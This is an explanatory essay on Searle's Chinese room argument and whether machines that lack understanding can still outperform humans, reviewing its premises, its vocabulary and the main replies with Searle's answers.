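# The Chinese room argument and whether machines without understanding can outperform humans

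## The question and the terms it uses

A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more reliably than any mathematician, yet few people would say that it understands numbers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) similarly granted that his adding machine could calculate but denied that it understood anything. The article became famous for a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions well by following a rule book. Searle meant it to show that running a program, however good the output, is never enough for understanding. By the mid-1990s philosophers and scientists had published well over a hundred articles on the thought experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

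Most of those articles ask whether Searle was right. A different question is whether, if he was, machines that understand nothing could still outperform people. Calculators already do so in arithmetic. It is much less obvious how far this extends to chess, conversation, medicine or scientific research, and the answer depends partly on what "understand" and "outperform" mean.

### Doing, understanding and being conscious

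People tend to confuse three questions about a machine, especially once it can hold a conversation: what it can do, whether it understands what it is doing, and whether it is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all. They test ability by setting tasks and scoring the results. They cannot judge whether a machine understands until they say what they mean by "understand". Consciousness is harder still to assess, because there is no widely accepted way to measure it.

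A claim about performance, in the narrow sense used here, is a claim about results on a task and assumes nothing about what went on inside the person or machine doing it. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add; people do the adding, using the machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a related view, that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. Both views are compatible with counting how many sums come out right.

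According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness, or that a robot might be about as conscious as a dog and still understand no language. It therefore takes a further argument to get from "it is not conscious" to "it does not understand", or from either of these to "it will do badly".

### The vocabulary of the debate

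Searle's main claim rests on a distinction between syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form alone. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. In Searle's example, someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, and it types back "4" because a rule links one string of shapes to another. The process doesn't use the fact that "4" stands for the number four. Searle holds that the meaning is entirely in the minds of the people who write the program and read the screen.

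Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which has little to do with intending. A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather, but a vague anxiety with no object does not. Searle distinguished the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of written sentences, which are about something only insofar as somebody interprets them. He held that a computer's states, like sentences, have only derived intentionality. Some of his critics reject the distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, held that all intentionality is derived, including that of human thoughts.

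Searle also introduced the terms strong AI and weak AI, which are easy to misread today because "strong" does not refer to capability. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance by letting psychologists state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and literally understands. Searle had no objection to weak AI. On his definitions, a slow and clumsy program would confirm strong AI if it understood the few sentences it could handle, but outperforming every living person would not be enough.

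Strong AI is based on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do in a system and not by what the system is made of. Similarly, anything that holds a door open counts as a doorstop, whether it is wood or rubber. Functionalists consider this a strength of their theory because it allows that an extraterrestrial with a very different body could feel pain. If what matters is how a system processes information, then a computer running the right program could have mental states too. Searle rejected this because he thought that minds depend on the particular causal powers of brains. He argued that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

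In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that if a computer can pass for a human in a typed conversation, people should count it as intelligent. The Turing test, as this is now called, measures only performance. Turing kept the examiner from seeing what the respondent is made of so that prejudice would not affect the verdict. Searle objected to the inference from passing the test to understanding. He argued that two systems could both pass even if only one of them understood. He did not argue that a machine would fail. In his thought experiment, nobody can tell the Chinese room's answers from a native speaker's, so it sets no limit on what a program can do.

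### Two senses of "understand"

"Understand" has at least two senses in this debate. Conscious understanding means grasping a meaning with awareness of it, as a fluent reader does with a sentence. Functional understanding means having internal models of a subject that support correct inferences in new cases, with or without awareness.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the functional sense with two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of recorded observations, while EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On a test, LOOK-UP might score 83% and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the recorded observations. But if the table has entries for two and three seconds and none for two and a half, LOOK-UP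 cannot give a distance for that time, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. EQUATION can handle new cases because it contains something that corresponds to the way distance depends on time. So even in the functional sense, which involves no mystery about inner experience, the system that understands less can do better on a particular test.

Chen and colleagues sort existing accounts of understanding into two kinds without choosing one definition. Some accounts locate understanding in a system's internal models, and others locate it in the system's abilities. They treat subjective experience, or the right kind of causal history, as an optional further requirement for either kind. The functional sense borrows from both. Freeborn (2026) defends a version of it in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. In his version, a system understands something when it contains an adequate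 internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the thing modelled, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that present-day neural networks often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt, the guest on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, also has an account that does not depend on subjective awareness. He and his colleagues have begun to ask whether one benchmark could measure degrees of understanding in both humans and machines.

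Other philosophers think this leaves out something essential. A person who knows that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth may understand the fact quite differently after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, and perhaps only a conscious being can come to understand it in that new way. Searle later moved toward this view. In 1980 he wrote about understanding and intentionality, but by 2010 he was describing the conclusion of the same argument as a claim about consciousness as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift.

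Mixing the two senses can make people seem to disagree when they may not. In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story does not state whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants can answer that he did not. Schank said that his program SAM understood such stories, and in 1978 he explained that he meant it could build a linked causal chain representing what took place. Searle replied that the computer's understanding was "zero", whereas his own understanding of German was partial.

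Both men could be right. A programmer can check whether SAM builds the causal chain, and Searle could accept the result while insisting that nothing in the machine knows what a hamburger is. They seem to contradict each other because they use "understand" both for the ability to link events and for an awareness of what the words mean. Searle does, however, really disagree with anyone who claims that SAM's cognition is exactly the same as a human being's. His target was that bolder claim about computers, which he found in the work of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

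### Hand-written programs and trained networks

Schank's team built SAM by hand, deciding what belonged in the restaurant outline and writing the rules that used it, so the program's few sentences of output could rarely surprise them. The engineers of a neural network, by contrast, write a fixed series of fairly simple arithmetic operations that combine an input with many adjustable numbers called parameters, but they do not choose the values of those numbers. A training procedure runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers know the hardware and the arithmetic completely, but with billions of parameters they still struggle to work out what procedure the trained network follows. Searle meant his argument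 to cover any program, so replacing hand-written rules with trained parameters does not by itself answer it.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. They first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"). The network converts each token into a list of numbers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "the cat sat on the", where the right continuation is "mat". After "what is the capital of France?" it is "Paris", so good prediction requires getting some facts right. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step: P(the, cat, sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the, cat), where the bar means "given". A simple table of word counts could not do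 this for long passages, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, and almost none of them appear in any text. A network can assign probabilities to sequences absent from its training data. To write, the model selects a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process. Developers usually then train the model further with examples of instructions and good responses, human ratings of its answers, and, for so-called reasoning models, practice at producing intermediate working before a final answer.

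### What "better than humans" can mean

Anyone who claims that a machine outperforms humans should specify which humans and what equipment they have. The simplest comparison is between the machine and an unaided person, meaning someone who does the task without that machine. Other tools still matter, since it is harder for a calculator to outperform a mathematician with pencil and paper than one working in her head. A second comparison is between a person working with the machine and the same person working alone. If the person does better with the machine, researchers call the improvement augmentation. A third comparison is between the team of person and machine and the machine alone. If the team does better than both the person alone and the machine alone, the result is called synergy.

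These comparisons can give different results, even for a calculator. On a page of sums, a person with a calculator easily beats a person without one, but would not beat a calculator that received the sums automatically, since the person can add little except typing errors. On a tax return, the person and calculator together do better than either alone, and the calculator produces nothing until someone decides which figures to enter. The question of understanding also applies to the team. Chen and colleagues allow that a person and a language model might understand a problem as a unit, without either of them having that understanding.

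The most ambitious claims about machine performance concern superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field that matters to them, according to the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a discussion series on his 2014 book. This definition depends only on performance. The calculator fails to meet it because arithmetic is only one domain, and whether it understands numbers is irrelevant. In an earlier formulation, which required superiority over the best human brains in practically every field, Bostrom explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Magnus Vinding quotes that passage in his essay *Consciousness* and objects that the matter cannot be left open, because an entity without consciousness could not surpass the best humans in general wisdom or scientific creativity. His objection is a prediction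 about what unconscious machines will be unable to do, so evidence about performance can count for or against it.

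## The Chinese room argument step by step

Searle wrote his 1980 article in response to the story programs that Roger Schank's group had built at Yale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computers were faster and cheaper by the late 1970s, and some AI researchers had begun to claim that their programs could understand English sentences using a database of background information. Schank's programs made a good test case because they could answer questions whose answers weren't stated in the story. They could infer that a man whose hamburger was burned hadn't eaten it, and that a man who was very pleased with his hamburger and left a large tip had.

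Searle separated two claims that supporters of strong AI made about such a program. One was that the machine literally understands the story, and the other was that the program explains how people understand stories. He added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank. He said he picked Schank's work mainly because he knew it best. The same reasoning, he said, would apply to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program of the 1960s, and to any other computer simulation of human thought.

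### Inside the room

Searle tested theories of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory describes. If strong AI is right, understanding Chinese is a matter of running the right program, so he imagined running it himself.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. He never learns what the people outside call these things. To them, the first batch is a "script", Schank's term for a stored outline like the one about restaurants. The second is a story, the third is a set of questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers.

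The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, which is all that Searle means by "formal". In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle gave the example of a rule for taking a certain squiggle from one basket and putting it next to a different squiggle from another. Someone might hand in a question about his favourite colour, and he might hand back a sentence meaning that he likes blue best but is also fond of green, without knowing that either one is about colours. Each part of the room corresponds to part of a computer:

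| In the room | In a computer |
|---|---|
| The person following the rules | The computer, or more narrowly its processor |
| The rule book in English | The program |
| The people who wrote the rule book | The programmers |
| The baskets of Chinese symbols | The database |
| Scratch paper for intermediate steps | Working memory |
| Symbols that people hand in | Input (the questions) |
| Symbols that the person hands out | Output (the answers) |

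In the 1980 version, the people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English. To them, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he writes the English ones by understanding the words and the Chinese ones by matching shapes. Since the same person writes both, a difference in intelligence or effort cannot explain why he understands only the English.

Searle firmly rejected the claim that the machine understands. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks in the room, and he understands no Chinese, so the computer doesn't either. He was more careful about the claim that the program explains human understanding. He admitted he had not shown it to be false, since people might conceivably be running some program when they understand English. He argued only that a program is not enough for understanding, and that nobody had given any reason to think it contributes.

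Several earlier thought experiments resemble this one. Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would see parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program in plain English that a person could carry out without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain, and asked whether the whole nation could be in pain.

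Leibniz used the idea to conclude that no physical system could think, but Searle believed that brains are physical systems that think. Unlike Dneprov and Block, Searle also gave all the work of running the program to one person, so that this person can report whether he understands.

### The short argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument against strong AI in a form close to this:

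1. If strong AI is true, there is a program, C, that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. I could run C and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The word "any" matters because it means a single exception would refute the claim. Supporters of strong AI cannot easily drop it, since they hold that only the program matters, not the hardware. Searle emphasised in 1990 that his target was the view that computers with the right programs must be thinking, because thinking is nothing more than running the program. He was not attacking the idea that such computers might, for all anyone knows, be thinking.

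The understanding also has to come from running the program. A native Chinese speaker who followed the rule book would understand every word, but only because she already knew Chinese. Searle wrote in 1980 that even if Chinese speakers miraculously turned out to be running Schank's program, a set of water pipes could run it too without understanding anything.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Both premises are about what is possible in principle, because in 1980 no program could converse fluently in Chinese and nobody could work through one by hand at a normal speaking pace. A more serious difficulty is deciding what is supposed to understand. Schank's 1978 paper attributed understanding to the computer in its title and to the program in its text. If the thing that is supposed to understand is not the person in the room, the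 person's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether it understands. Many replies to Searle start from this point.

### The version with three premises

The short argument does not explain why the person in the room fails to understand. Searle offered an explanation in 1984, in the BBC lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* and in the book chapter *Can Computers Think?*. Its core is an argument with three premises:

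1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Minds have semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, a program alone is not enough for a mind.

Searle regarded the premise about programs as true by definition. Programmers specify what a computer does in terms of abstract symbols. For example, a rule might tell a machine to erase a certain symbol and move the tape one square to the left if it reads that symbol while in a certain state. The rule works the same way whatever the symbol stands for. He thought the premise about minds was an obvious fact. When someone wonders whether interest rates will fall, the words that go through her head are about interest rates only because she attaches meanings to the words.

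The Chinese room supports the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. The person in the room has all the syntax that a program could supply but never learns what any symbol means. Searle later added a variation in which the person treats the symbols as chess moves, while an observer outside reads them as stock-market predictions. The same shuffling of symbols fits all these readings, so he concluded that the shuffling cannot determine what the symbols mean.

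It is less clear how much this premise depends on the thought experiment. In 1990 Searle wrote that the room had "demonstrated" the premise, but also that the premise is, at one level, true by definition. In 1984 he called the story a reminder of something everyone already knew. If he is defining syntax as form without meaning, the premise is safe, but the argument then depends on whether a running computer has only syntax. Several of his critics think it could also have meaning because, unlike a program on a shelf, it is a physical device whose states cause one another. If the premise is instead a claim about what symbol processing can produce, the room is the main evidence for it, and the argument is only as strong as the judgement that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

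Searle insisted that better technology would not affect his argument. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that neural networks might escape it, because their many simple elements work in parallel, somewhat as neurons do. Searle replied by imagining a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and carry out the operations of the network's nodes and connections. He also pointed out that a machine working one step at a time can compute anything a parallel machine can, so one person could do all the network's calculations alone, given enough time. For a present-day language model, the rule book would consist mostly of instructions for multiplying and adding billions of numbers, and following them would not teach the person Chinese either.

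### What brains have that programs lack

If a program is not enough for a mind, something else must be responsible for the minds that exist. Searle added the premise that brains cause minds, which he took to be a plain fact about the world. One of his examples was thirst. The molecule angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and this firing causes at least some kinds of thirst.

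From this and the earlier conclusion, Searle inferred that brains do not cause minds solely by running a program. He also inferred that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. Materials other than brain tissue could have such powers. If Martians plainly had mental states and their heads turned out to contain green slime, he would conclude that the slime could do what brains do. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he compared this to flight. Aeroplanes don't need feathers, but like birds they do need the power to overcome gravity.

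Another of Searle's comparisons is less successful. He argued that if a petrol engine drives a car at 75 miles per hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power. But if the petrol engine has power to spare, a weaker diesel engine could also reach 75. Likewise, a system with fewer powers than a brain might still produce a mind. The comparison shows only that a system must have enough power to produce a mind. Searle came close to saying this in the letter, where he hoped that his claim sounded like a tautology, but a tautology does not tell an engineer which features of the brain to copy.

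Searle's appeal to causal powers also explains why he was unimpressed by computer models of the brain. He distinguished simulating a process from duplicating it. A programmer could model every step in the digestion of a pizza without digesting any pizza. In the letter he imagined modelling the effect of cocaine with beer cans arranged like synapses and ping-pong balls in place of a neurotransmitter, and remarked that no neurobiologist would seriously think the beer cans felt high. He thought understanding was like pain and love in this respect, in that a computer could simulate it without producing it.

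Supporters of strong AI can reply that thinking differs from digestion because it consists of processing information. Searle had already answered in 1980 that "processing information" is ambiguous. In one sense, people process information when they work on an arithmetic problem, knowing what the numerals stand for, and Searle denied that computers do this. In the other sense, something only has to go in, change and come out, so stomachs and thermostats process information too. He argued that computers and minds share nothing distinctive in either sense.

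### Features that depend on an observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association about ten years after the original article, Searle went further and questioned whether anything is a computer in its own right. Some features of an object, such as its mass, are intrinsic, meaning that they do not depend on what anybody thinks of it. Others are relative to an observer. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it would not function as a chair until somebody used it as one.

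Searle argued that computing is relative to an observer in the same way. A voltage in a circuit counts as a 1 only because engineers treat it as a 1. He even claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the structure of the program. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation would probably rule out the wall. But he thought computation would still depend on somebody's interpretation, so nobody could discover that the brain is a computer the way biologists discovered that the heart is a pump.

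Searle stressed that this is a separate argument. The Chinese room was meant to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, whereas he was now claiming that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. In 1980 he had assumed that computers have syntax. A reader can therefore accept the Chinese room argument and reject the later one, which has some implausible results. The biologist John Maynard Smith, replying to Searle's letter in The New York Review of Books, objected that a thing does not become a computer just because someone can describe it in computational terms. He noted that people can use a computer to simulate digestion or the weather, but they cannot use a digestive tract to simulate the weather. This difference between the two objects seems real, whatever people call them.

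### What Searle does not claim

The exchange with Maynard Smith began with a misunderstanding. In a review of Roger Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Maynard Smith took Searle to believe that a computer could not be conscious because it was made of transistors and not neurons. Searle answered that he had concluded that running a program is not by itself enough to guarantee a mind, not that computers cannot be conscious or that only systems made of neurons can be.

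Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded humans as biological machines. He also thought that an artificial machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causes, as a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person presumably would. In 1990 he wrote that it was "up for grabs" whether something made of silicon could do so. He even accepted that digital computers can think, in the trivial sense that a brain thinks and can be described as a computer.

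Maynard Smith was not satisfied, and asked what consciousness depends on if it depends neither on what the parts are made of nor on how they are arranged. In his letter, Searle had described the processes responsible as specific but "still largely unknown", and had left it to biologists to find them. That is reasonable for an unsolved scientific problem, but it limits what anyone can conclude about actual machines. A real computer is more than a program. It also gives off heat and hums, and Searle saw no logical reason why it could not give off consciousness as well. He dismissed the idea as scientifically out of the question, but he did not claim that the Chinese room refuted it.

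### Why the argument sets no limit on performance

Searle also wrote, in his letter to The New York Review of Books, that it should be possible in principle to build computers that exceed people in many kinds of activities. He described the human brain as in many respects a fairly primitive device that evolved to cope with life as a hunter-gatherer. He thought a machine outdoing people at calculation would be no more surprising than a motorcycle outrunning a sprinter. He denied only that such successes reveal how the human mind works.

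Searle's argument depends on the assumption that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If they were noticeably worse, a supporter of strong AI could say that the person was running the wrong program, and that the right one would have produced understanding. Searle blocks this reply by stipulating that nobody could tell the room's answers from a native speaker's. Because he assumes this, he cannot conclude that a system without understanding will give bad answers.

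The distinction between simulation and duplication does not limit a machine's performance either. A simulated storm leaves the streets dry, but the Chinese room produces real Chinese sentences. If one of them gives correct directions to the railway station, a traveller who follows those directions will get there, whether or not anything in the room knows what a station is.

Searle assumed that the rule book exists and never tried to show that anyone could write it. There may be tasks that no system can do well without understanding, at least in the functional sense. To establish that, someone would have to look at particular tasks or argue separately that doing them well requires understanding.

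## The main replies and Searle's answers

Before publishing the argument, Searle presented it to AI researchers at several universities, who disagreed about what was wrong with it. He answered six of their replies in the 1980 article. The journal printed 27 commentaries alongside it, and many more followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the critics by how much they concede. Some accept that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese but think that something else there might. Others accept that nothing in the room understands Chinese but propose a different computer system that would. The rest don't accept that the story gives a clear case of not understanding.

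| Reply | What its supporters concede | What they think could understand | Searle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | The person doesn't understand Chinese | The person, rule book and papers together | He could memorise everything and still not understand |
| Virtual mind | The person doesn't understand Chinese | A separate mind that the running program creates | The Chinese-answering part of him would only match shapes |
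| Robot | Nothing in the room understands | A computer with sensors and limbs | Camera input is only more symbols |
| Brain simulator | A program like Schank's doesn't understand | A computer that copies a Chinese speaker's neurons | Water pipes could copy the same pattern |
| Other minds | Nothing | Anything that passes the tests people pass | The issue is what understanding is, not how to detect it |
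| Intuition | At most, that the room seems not to understand | Possibly the room, or even the person | Some cases of not understanding are clear, and this is one |

### The systems reply

The person in the room plays only the part of a computer's processor, and he could not answer the questions without the rule book, the symbols and the scratch paper. Supporters of the systems reply agree that he doesn't understand Chinese but hold that the whole system does. The Churchlands argued similarly that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does.

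Searle answered by imagining that he memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. He concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because everything in it is in him. He was a little embarrassed to give even this answer, since he found it so implausible that combining a person who doesn't understand Chinese with bits of paper could produce understanding.

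The weak step is from "he doesn't understand" to "nothing in him understands", because parts of a person can do things the person can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland gave the example of catching a cricket ball. Modules in the brain solve difficult equations to make the catch possible, even if the fielder knows no mathematics. Likewise, a part of Searle might understand Chinese even though Searle himself does not.

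Searle had considered the idea that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He objected that they would not be remotely alike. The English subsystem, he argued, knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But this describes what Searle, the English speaker, knows about the Chinese symbols, and whether the Chinese subsystem knows more is the point in dispute.

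Searle's stronger objection was to ask what reason anyone has, apart from the good answers, to think that the system understands. If there is no other reason, the systems reply assumes that passing the Turing test is enough for understanding, which is what the thought experiment questions. Searle also thought that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that his stomach understands, since it too processes information in a loose sense. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats could be said to have beliefs, and Searle replied that a theory is false if it doesn't distinguish minds from thermostats.

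This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that all information processing involves understanding. Supporters of the systems reply can require more, such as the ability to answer new questions about unfamiliar stories using an internal model of what happened in them. No stomach does this, but the room might, and it could then have functional understanding even if the person inside doesn't understand the stories. Conscious understanding is harder to defend, because good answers alone aren't a reason to believe that a person and a pile of paper together have an experience that the person lacks, and someone would have to explain why they should.

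### The virtual mind reply

In 1980 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, among others, suggested that a running program might create a mind distinct from both the person in the room and the room as a whole. This avoids attributing understanding to the whole room, which is a rather odd candidate because it includes objects such as pencils. A character in a video game, for example, can be stupid and speak only English, though neither is true of the console. On this view, supporters of strong AI should claim only that running the right program creates understanding, not that the computer itself understands.

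The philosopher David Cole, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the argument, defends this reply by considering what the room would be asked. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what other people did in restaurants, but a room that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, because his height, breakfast and opinions don't affect what he writes when he follows the rule book. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them doesn't show that nobody does.

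Cole then imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express different memories and beliefs from the Korean ones, and each set includes a denial of knowing any of the other language. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so if there are minds behind the answers, there must be two. Neither can be identical with the operator or with the system as a whole, because there is only one of each.

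Cole's case suggests how to count the minds that a program creates, if it creates any. A novelist can write dialogue for two characters who share no language, and nobody infers that the book contains two minds. Cole's case still weakens Searle's argument, because Searle's evidence was that he would not understand Chinese himself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that Searle had done nothing to rule out separate minds existing in one system at the same time. Roger Sperry's experiments on people with surgically divided brains also suggest that one brain may support two centres of consciousness.

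The physicist Roger Penrose finds the virtual mind reply very implausible. He imagines Searle's Chinese gym enlarged to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and doubts that this could produce a disembodied understanding that did not affect the consciousness of the people doing it. In a 1992 exchange called "Virtual Symposium on Virtual Minds", the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also defended Searle and dismissed virtual minds as extravagant metaphysics.

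Harnad's complaint is fair insofar as nobody has a test for whether a program has created a mind or only a convincing character. Penrose's doubt is less persuasive because it would apply to brains too. In an earlier thought experiment, Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew exactly what it was doing. The neurons would find it just as implausible that squirting chemicals at one another produced someone who understood English, even though it does.

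### The robot reply

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, or have heard one described in terms of things they already know. The computer in the room has had no such contact with the world. Supporters of the robot reply concede that the computer doesn't understand, and propose to put it in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, so that it could learn as a child does. Around 1980 many philosophers were coming to believe that words get their meaning partly from causal connections with the things they refer to, and a robot could have such connections.

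Searle first pointed out that this reply abandons strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on something besides a program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out make the motors move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. The camera only gives him more symbols to match, and he still doesn't learn what any of them mean.

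Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who developed the computational theory of mind, agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he argued that Searle had ruled out only one kind of connection between symbols and the world, the kind that passes through a man sitting in the robot's head. Another kind might work, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. His argument seems right as far as it goes, because the failure of one kind of connection doesn't show that every kind would fail.

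By 1991 Fodor had changed his reply. He now held that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with nobody in between, so Searle in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms he had received. Fodor's condition also fits poorly with the history of computing. During the Second World War, Turing wrote programs in English for human "computers", who did not need to know what the programs were for, and it would be strange to deny that these people ran the programs.

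Cole's argument about separate minds also applies to the robot. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, the answer might be "I see you!" If someone telephones Searle and asks him the same question in English, he will probably complain that he sees only the same four walls. And if the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo while Searle worked through his notebooks, Searle would not be guilty of anything. The philosopher Tim Crane argued instead that Searle would eventually learn what the symbols meant if he acted among Chinese speakers. That is plausible if Searle is walking about outdoors with the rules in his head, but much less plausible if he doesn't know that he is inside a robot.

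The robot reply therefore does not refute Searle's conclusion about programs, but it matters for machines because a robot that understood would still be an artificial system with a computer for a brain. It remains an open question which connections to the world would give the robot's symbols meaning, a problem known as symbol grounding. Another is whether those connections would also give it any awareness. Harnad thinks that symbols need grounding in sensing and acting, but he has argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

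### The brain simulator reply

Another reply changes the computer's program. Instead of using information about restaurants, the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. The speaker understands the story, and the computer goes through the same sequence of firings, so it seems arbitrary to say that only the speaker understands.

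Searle thought this an odd reply for supporters of strong AI, who were supposed to believe that psychologists can explain the mind without studying the brain. To answer it, he imagined a man operating a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up which valves to turn, and once he has turned them all, the Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who believed that the man and the pipes understood together, he replied that the man could in principle do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. The simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not what he thought mattered, their power to cause mental states.

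The evidence here is weaker than in the original room, where the person in charge of the symbols could report that he didn't understand them. The man with the valves is only helping the water along, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so Searle has to rely on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that one could say the same of brains, which work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans think.

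In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn posed a harder case for Searle. He imagined replacing a person's brain cells, a little at a time, with computer chips that respond to every input exactly as the cells did. If Searle was right, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would probably go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's version connects this with the Chinese room. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons. When the first one fails, surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it and link it by radio to Searle's room. Whenever neighbouring neurons stimulate it, a light goes on in the room. Searle follows his program to work some valves and switches, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals as the original would have. Neither man knows about the other. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more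 and more neurons, and Otto's behaviour never changes. The question is whether Otto would notice a difference, and if so, when and why.

Asking Otto whether he still understands would not help, because the signals to his mouth are unchanged and he will always say that he understands perfectly well. If Searle is right, Otto's understanding must either vanish with the loss of some particular neuron or fade gradually while he insists that nothing has changed. The philosopher David Chalmers uses such cases to argue that if one system could be turned into another step by step, it is implausible that only the first has a basic mental property. Gradual change can remove something, since a man who loses his hairs one by one does end up bald. But he can usually tell, and it is strange to suppose that someone could lose all understanding and be unable to notice or say so.

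Searle conceded that if a robot combined these features and behaved exactly like a person, it would be "irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. Once he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, he would regard it as an ingenious dummy. Some researchers also replied that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers brains have. His only objection was that this redefined AI as anything that artificially produces thought, and so no longer defended the claim he was attacking.

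### The other minds reply

Searle's willingness to change his mind about the robot raises the question of how anyone knows that other people understand. Supporters of the other minds reply say that the only evidence is what people do, so a computer that passes the same tests should also be credited with understanding. Turing held a similar position.

Searle gave the other minds reply only a short paragraph. He said the issue was what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that understanding can't be just computation and its output, because the room has both without understanding. As for how he knows, he said that cognitive scientists assume that minds exist, just as physicists assume that physical objects exist.

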